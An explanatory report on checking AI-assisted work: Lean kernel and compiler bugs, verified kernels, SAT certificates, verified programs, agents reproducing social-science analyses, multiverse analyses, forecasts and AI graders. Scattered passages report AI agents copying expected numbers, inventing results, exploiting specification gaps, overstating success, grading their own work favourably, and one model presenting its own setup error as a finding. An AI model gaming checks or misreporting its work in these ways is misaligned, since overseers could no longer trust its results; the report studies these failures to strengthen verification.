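A more famous case came in July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that Lean's kernel skipped a check on some arguments in definitions of nested data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of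 a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour.

A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel, had also accepted the disproof, which exploited both the bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. Nanoda's developer had already fixed the latter in the current version. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers, which he considered a constant burden that fails when needed. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. De Moura supplied some counterevidence two days later, reporting that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI system to search Lean's kernel for more bugs and that nanoda caught every one the system found. A second checker is useful, but readers need current versions of both the kernel and the checker.

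Paulson's deeper complaint is that Lean puts too much into its kernel. Lean's developers are now simplifying it and have begun to prove kernels correct. Claude wrote one such kernel, con-leche, and its proof of consistency under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche as written cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof. To matter, a mistake in that proof would have to get past the official kernel and also let con-leche accept a false theorem.

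A correct program can still give wrong results if its compiler produces faulty machine code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

In September, Trail of Bits, the company behind the false quantum proof described earlier, found a compiler-level problem in Lean. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. By definition, the function should return an empty text when given an extremely distant starting position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Someone could therefore use compiled code in a proof to conclude that an empty text was not empty. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

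The bug affected Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's proof, but it does not put the proof in doubt. Lean lists an extra axiom for any theorem that relies on compiled code, and the theorems in Alpöge's proof depend only on the three standard axioms.

Accepting the proof still requires trusting only a few things. Set theory has to be consistent, and the various kernels, compilers and computers must not all have made errors that let the same false proof through. Mathlib's definition of the zeta function also has to be right, but mathematicians can check that by reading it.

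### Errors in published proofs

Formalization can also expose errors in work that people have relied on for decades. The published proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalized it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A kernel doesn't accept a proof until every gap is filled, including the small ones that human readers often skip because they can see how to fill them. The finished proof therefore also shows that the errors were repairable.

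Proofs without a formal version are still vulnerable to small errors. Buzzard notes that OpenAI retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

### Proving that no solution exists

Other programs produce certificates that a simple checker can test. SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions. If they find a solution, it serves as its own certificate. If none exists, modern solvers produce a list of deductions showing that every combination fails.

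Take four rules for a meeting:

1. Ann or Ben must come.
2. If Ben comes, Ann must come.
3. If Ann comes, Ben must come.
4. They must not both come.

The solver's proof has two lines, "Ann comes" and "contradiction". To test the first line, the checker assumes that Ann stays away. Rule 1 then forces Ben to come and rule 2 forces Ann to come, which contradicts the assumption. Given that Ann comes, rule 3 forces Ben to come and rule 4 forbids it, so no arrangement works. The checker only has to follow forced choices and never has to guess, which is the hard part of the solver's job.

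In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method to determine whether one can colour each whole number red or blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825. A list of 7,824 colours proves the first claim. The proof of the second took up 200 terabytes, which is small compared with the number of possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

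Such a certificate concerns the list of yes-or-no conditions, which may not express the original question correctly. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later ruled out this error for the colouring problem by stating the problem in the proof assistant Coq and proving that the translation into conditions was correct. They then checked the solver's result with a program they had also proved correct.

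### Programs that come with proofs

Programmers can use Dafny, a programming language, or Verus, a tool for Rust, to prove that software meets a specification. They state what must hold before and after each function runs, and Dafny or Verus translates this into logical conditions for an automatic solver to check. This takes less work than a Lean proof, but the user has to trust the translator and the solver, which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

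AI systems now write many of these proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates don't show exactly how much harder Lean is. The results are also more than a year old, and con-leche is a far larger job than a typical benchmark task. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for practical use.

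The usual weakness is the specification. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A model rewarded for passing the check has an incentive to find such gaps, and a model that writes both the program and the specification can create one by accident.

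Human experts make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a public dispute with the developers of the cryptography library libcrux, reports an error that had been in the library's specification of the encryption method ML-KEM since the first version in August 2024. A proof that the code matched the specification should have exposed the mismatch, but the developers had told the proof tool to accept that part without checking it. The project's status page nevertheless listed it as verified.

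Bugs can also lie just outside the code that a proof covers. AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. Bowne and Spindler (2026) summarise a test in which Claude helped to run it 105 million times on unusual inputs and found two bugs, both outside the verified code. kirancodes (2026), in *who watches the watchers*, traces one to Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. A 156-byte file is labelled as containing the largest amount of data that the computer can express. The runtime adds a little space for its own records, the total exceeds that limit and wraps around to a small number, and the program reserves 23 bytes for data that may be far longer.

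Even so, formal proof can find errors that an AI reviewer misses. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs that formal proof revealed in critical parts of the Monad blockchain after Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked them.

### Why the author does not matter

Most of the other methods depend on the honesty or competence of someone, such as a receipt's signer or a chip maker. A kernel checks the same steps whether a famous mathematician, a language model or a fraud wrote the proof. De Moura makes it a design rule that the kernel must reject bad proofs by itself, however they reach it.

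The rule matters more as AI systems write more of the proofs. Some people worry that a model told to prove something difficult might look for a bug in Lean instead. Breitner has not yet seen a model try this without being asked. If one did, the defences would be the same as against a dishonest person: a trusted statement, a short list of axioms and several up-to-date kernels.

Torres reports that at about the time of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written by hand. It had no formal version, so readers had to look for mistakes in the text, and within hours some, using AI models, reported problems. Alpöge's proof was hundreds of times longer, and he works for the company that sells Claude, but neither fact gave the Lean community a reason to doubt the result once the kernels had accepted it.

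## Data analysis, causal claims and forecasts: what re-running the work leaves unchecked

Unlike a theorem proved in Lean, the result of a data analysis depends on how people collected the data and on the analyst's choices, such as which cases to leave out. If the analyst publishes a hash of the data file, the code, the exact version of each program, and the seed for any random numbers, anyone with the same file can still check the computation by rerunning the code and comparing the tables.

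### Running published analyses again

The second run often fails at the start because the code looks for a folder on the author's computer or needs software that has since changed. AI agents have become good at fixing these problems. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code behind 54 papers, without titles or authors' names, and set them 221 tasks, most of which required a specific result. Ten of the tasks were impossible. For the others, the team had chosen results that came out the same in three manual runs, so a wrong answer was the agent's error.

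Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of the tasks right, and every task right for 78 percent of the papers. OpenAI's Codex got 62.1 percent of the tasks right, and every task right for 35.8 percent of the papers, partly because it gave no answer for 18 percent of the tasks. The team left out papers whose code doesn't work, so these rates don't measure how much of social science is reproducible.

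The ten impossible tasks lacked data or code, and both agents recognised all ten. When the researchers supplied the published paper, the success rate fell to 63 percent for Claude Code and 90 percent for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the expected numbers from the paper. When the agents were told to look for defensible methods that came closest to the paper's results, the rates were 70 and 60 percent. An auditor should therefore hide the published results from the agent, or at least check that a program produced each number.

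In a harder test, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers, but not the code or the results, and had them write the analysis themselves (*Read the Paper, Write the Code*). People had already reproduced all 48 papers from the original code. For the three best agents, 85 to 91 percent of the estimated effects had the same sign as the published ones. More than 80 percent of the best agent's estimates were within the published margin of error. Most of the discrepancies arose because the papers did not fully describe the original analysis.

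### Many analysts, one dataset

Even with a clear question and good data, competent analysts disagree. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams used the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated this kind of study with AI agents. They used the referee data, data from an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a precise definition of the number to report, and made every other choice itself. Four models and five sets of instructions produced 4,946 runs. An AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results.

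The 3,303 runs that passed still produced conflicting conclusions on all three datasets. In the survey data, some showed a weaker link between ideology and policy views among people who watch more television news, and others showed a stronger one. The estimate depended on choices such as how many background variables to include and whether to combine election years.

Encouraging the agent to look for an analysis that supported the hypothesis, rather than describing the hypothesis as implausible, raised the share of runs supporting it by 34 percentage points for the surveys and 66 points for the programming experiment. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible had only a modest effect. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with instructions to seek support, compared with 21 to 23 percent of the others, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

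In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) show how large the differences can be. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and six questions about market trends. One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1 percent a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 percent. Both answers can be right, because the dollar figure also reflects the rising share price.

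Some choices looked even more technical, such as whether to keep the sign of the correlation between successive price changes, a common measure of market efficiency. Agents that ignored the sign found a typical trend of +1.6 percent a year, and agents that kept it found –0.6 percent. The model also affected which measure agents chose. For this question, 87 percent of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correlation, while every agent running Opus 4.6 chose a different measure.

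All 150 runs could come with perfect evidence of the kinds described so far and still disagree, because the agents chose to compute different things. The data file has one hash, each tool call could have a signed receipt, and a zero-knowledge proof could show which model wrote each report. Re-running the saved code would give a rise in dollar volume and a fall in share volume every time.

Cheap analysis makes this easy to abuse. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study it followed took roughly 27 person-years. If a fifth of all runs support a claim, a firm that makes ten independent runs has a probability of

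1 – 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

of getting at least one that does, and it can publish that one with a valid receipt.

### Running all the reasonable analyses

A reader who suspects selective reporting can ask for the results of every defensible analysis, which statisticians call a multiverse. Gao and Xiao built a system that runs such analyses for published papers. One agent lists the possible choices. A second rejects invalid ones and picks the statistical test before anyone sees a result. A third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the code.

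They tried it on ten papers from a leading management journal. The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten, then ran 1,755 alternative analyses. A conclusion survived an analysis if the effect had the published direction and was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong less than 5 percent of the time. Five of the results show the range:

| Paper | Published direction | Conclusion survived | What mattered most |
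|---|---|---|---|
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | Which cases to include |
| J | 93% | 47% | A test for an effect before one was possible |
| A | 100% | 30% | Which background variables to include |
| C | 95% | 3% | Whether to treat records from one group as independent |
| H | 77% | 0% | Comparing the result with random reshuffles of who got the treatment |

The survival rate counts every analysis once, including near-duplicates, and depends on an AI agent's judgement of which analyses are valid, so a rate of 30 percent doesn't mean that the conclusion has a 30 percent chance of being true. The rate is more useful as a guide to which choices need to be justified. Most of the ten published papers didn't discuss the choices that could overturn their conclusions. At a median cost of $56 per paper, a journal could afford to look for these choices routinely.

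The list of choices will also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from AI analyses did not fit their fixed list. They give an example in which an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

### Committing to a plan

Preregistration is another way to limit selective reporting. Before seeing the data, researchers write down their hypothesis, measures, exclusions and statistical test. If they want to keep the plan from competitors, they can publish a cryptographic commitment to it and reveal the plan with the results. An analyst who committed to measuring trading volume in shares can't quietly switch to dollars after seeing that share volume fell.

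As with Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, readers need an independent date and a complete list of the commitments. They also need to know that the plan was written before the analyst had access to the data. An agent can analyse a public dataset fifty times overnight, and its operator can commit to a plan for the most impressive result the next morning. That commitment would still be valid and correctly dated. The evidence is better if the data didn't exist at the time of the commitment, or if the data's owner released the file only after receiving the hash.

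A vague plan leaves the analyst room for choice. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method from the referee study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. But Kohler and colleagues found gaps in published methods, which suggests that a few paragraphs of prose are often not enough. The analyst can remove most of the ambiguity by writing the code first, testing it on made-up data and committing to the code itself.

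A precise plan can still be a bad one. An analysis that follows it exactly may correctly report trading in dollars when the reader wanted to know about shares. It will also produce a misleading estimate if the plan leaves out another cause of the outcome.

### Causes

Data alone can't settle a causal claim, as an invented example shows. Energy prices fall in 50 countries and rise in another 50. Cheap energy lowers inflation, so most central banks in the first group cut interest rates. Cheap energy also helps those countries' economies grow.

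| | Cut rates | Did not cut rates |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices fell | 40 countries, growth of 6% | 10 countries, growth of 6% |
| Energy prices rose | 10 countries, growth of 3% | 40 countries, growth of 3% |

In this example the rate cuts have no effect, and growth is the same across each row. But the 50 countries that cut rates grew by an average of

(40 × 6 + 10 × 3) / 50 = 5.4 percent,

and the other 50 by 3.6 percent. An analyst whose file has no column for energy prices will find that a cut adds 1.8 points to growth.

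The same file, with 40 fast-growing countries among the 50 that cut rates and 10 among the 50 that didn't, could also come from a world in which energy prices don't matter and rate cuts do raise growth. Because the data are identical, a re-run or cryptographic proof would give the same result in both worlds. A bigger sample wouldn't help, since both worlds would produce the same proportions. To claim that rate cuts raise growth, the analyst has to assume that nothing outside the file affects both, and can't test that assumption with the file alone.

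Adding a column for energy prices solves this case, but other hidden causes may remain. Including or selecting on every available variable can also do harm. In one paper that Gao and Xiao examined, the original authors had selected cases using a variable that the treatment could have changed, which can create an apparent difference where none exists.

Random assignment is the standard remedy. If countries were randomly assigned to cut interest rates or not, the two groups would on average be the same in energy prices and every other background cause. Central banks won't set rates at random, so economists look for events that come close to random, and then have to argue that they are close enough.

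Some tests can count against a causal claim but can't prove one. A placebo test looks for the effect where the supposed cause couldn't have produced it, for example in data from before the cause. If the effect appears there, something else is probably producing it. Of the 91 analyses that supported Paper J's published conclusion, only one passed the placebo test. Passing is weaker evidence for a causal claim than failing is against it, because a hidden cause may have started at the same time as the treatment.

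The note on the Philippine economy has even less to work with, because it concerns one country in one year, with no comparison group.

### What a summary leaves out

A summary of research can describe every source accurately and still mislead by leaving others out. If four trials found that a drug works and six found that it doesn't, a summary of only the four passes every check on figures, quotations and links. Signed receipts can show which pages an agent opened, but not whether it found all the relevant studies.

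A narrower claim, such as that the summary covers every trial in a named registry on a given date, is easier to check. A program can repeat the search, and the registry could also prove that the query returned every matching entry. Neither check would find trials that the search terms missed, trials that never entered the registry, or unpublished results.

One missing study is enough to disprove a claim of completeness, so a sceptical reader can look for one. Comparing two separate searches also gives a rough estimate of how many studies are missing. Suppose the first search finds 40 studies and the second finds 30, including 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 percent. If the second search also found 60 percent of all the relevant studies, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 of them. The two searches together found 46, so about four are missing.

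The estimate assumes that the searches miss studies independently, which is doubtful for two AI agents. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted the same kind of trend line, and none used the approach that 58 percent of the human teams took, although the wording of the instructions may have contributed. If two agents tend to find the same studies, their results overlap more and the estimate of what is missing comes out too low.

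### Recommendations

A recommendation adds a judgement about what matters. Economists might agree that a rate cut would create 50,000 jobs and add 0.5 percent to prices. Somebody looking for work and a pensioner living on savings could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the central bank should cut rates.

A program can check whether a recommendation follows from stated weights, but no calculation shows which weights are right. Suppose a report is assessing a cut that would add 50,000 jobs but raise prices. If the report accepts an extra 0.2 percent on prices for every 10,000 jobs, it will accept a rise of up to 1 percent, and it recommends the cut because the expected rise is smaller than that. A reader who accepts only 0.05 percent for every 10,000 jobs has a limit of 0.25 percent, and would reject the same cut because the expected rise is larger. Publishing the weights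 lets readers substitute their own.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts have the advantage that the outcome eventually becomes known. The forecaster can commit to a probability now and open the commitment later. A common way to grade it is the Brier score,

(p – o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 – 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 – 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The Philippine note stated flatly that growth would exceed 5 percent. Read as a forecast of 100 percent, it will score 1, the worst possible result, if growth in 2026 falls short.

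Forecasters can expect the best score when they give the probability they believe. If an event has an 80 percent chance, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average. Forecasts of 60 percent and 100 percent would both average 0.20, which is worse.

A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In the same example, the event fails to happen one time in five, and in those cases someone who said 60 percent scores better than someone who said 80 percent. It takes about 64 independent events of this kind before the expected lead of the forecaster who says 80 percent is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

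The commitment also has to specify how the question will be settled. The answer to "Will growth in 2024 exceed 5.6 percent?" was no in January 2025, when the official figure was 5.6, and yes in April, after the revision to 5.7.

### Grading research by hand

Where no mechanical check exists, people who know the subject have to judge the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, did this with tasks from its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders used a list of requirements they would apply to an employee.

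In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The paper counts that as failure because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Running the same code again could have reproduced the finding, and every receipt would have been valid. Detecting the mistake required somebody who understood what the experiment was supposed to measure.

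Epoch AI published results for six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. The six included the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

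These results reflect one organisation's standards and a small number of tasks, and they leave out work that AI already does well enough. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

Other comparisons are more mixed. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare each AI product with one by a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more projects to that standard than earlier ones did. In political science, Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

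### AI as the grader

Bertran and colleagues had 4,946 transcripts, too many to grade by hand. An AI grader can read them all and compare each reported number with the program's output. It can also find subtle faults. In Gao and Xiao's ten assessments, the reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. In one case, the real effect contaminated a placebo test that an agent had built, so the test's output would have looked plausible. The reviewing agent noticed this before the human reviewers did.

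AI graders also have biases, including a preference for their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and sometimes made it worse. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the auditor and one of the four analysts. It rejected 18 percent of its own runs and between 26 and 48 percent of each other model's runs. Sonnet may have done better work, but the rejection rates alone can't rule out favouritism.

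AI review also does not resolve disagreements between defensible methods. After Gao and Xiao's 150 agents received written reviews from other AI agents, 42 percent changed their measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. The agents then read the five top-rated reports, and estimates within some groups converged sharply, apparently through imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement between AI analysts that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

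Graders are further limited when they see only the finished paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that one such automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation", and adds reviewers with access to the files behind the paper. Where success can be measured, measuring it is safer than asking any model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to discover a training method as good as a recent human one. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

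An imperfect grader can still reduce the number of errors. In the earlier test of figures in AI-written papers, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95 percent of the properly supported numbers and about 40 percent of those that belonged to something else. If one number in ten were misattached, keeping only the accepted numbers would lower that share to about 4.5 percent. The grader's results can help an editor decide where to look first, but a paper with a hundred accepted numbers would still contain four or five wrong ones.

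An AI grader's objections are more useful than its approval because they give a person something specific to check. If the grader points to a faulty line of code or a missing study, someone can confirm the fault without repeating the whole review. An organisation that wants to rely on approvals has to grade a random sample of the approved work by hand and count the mistakes.
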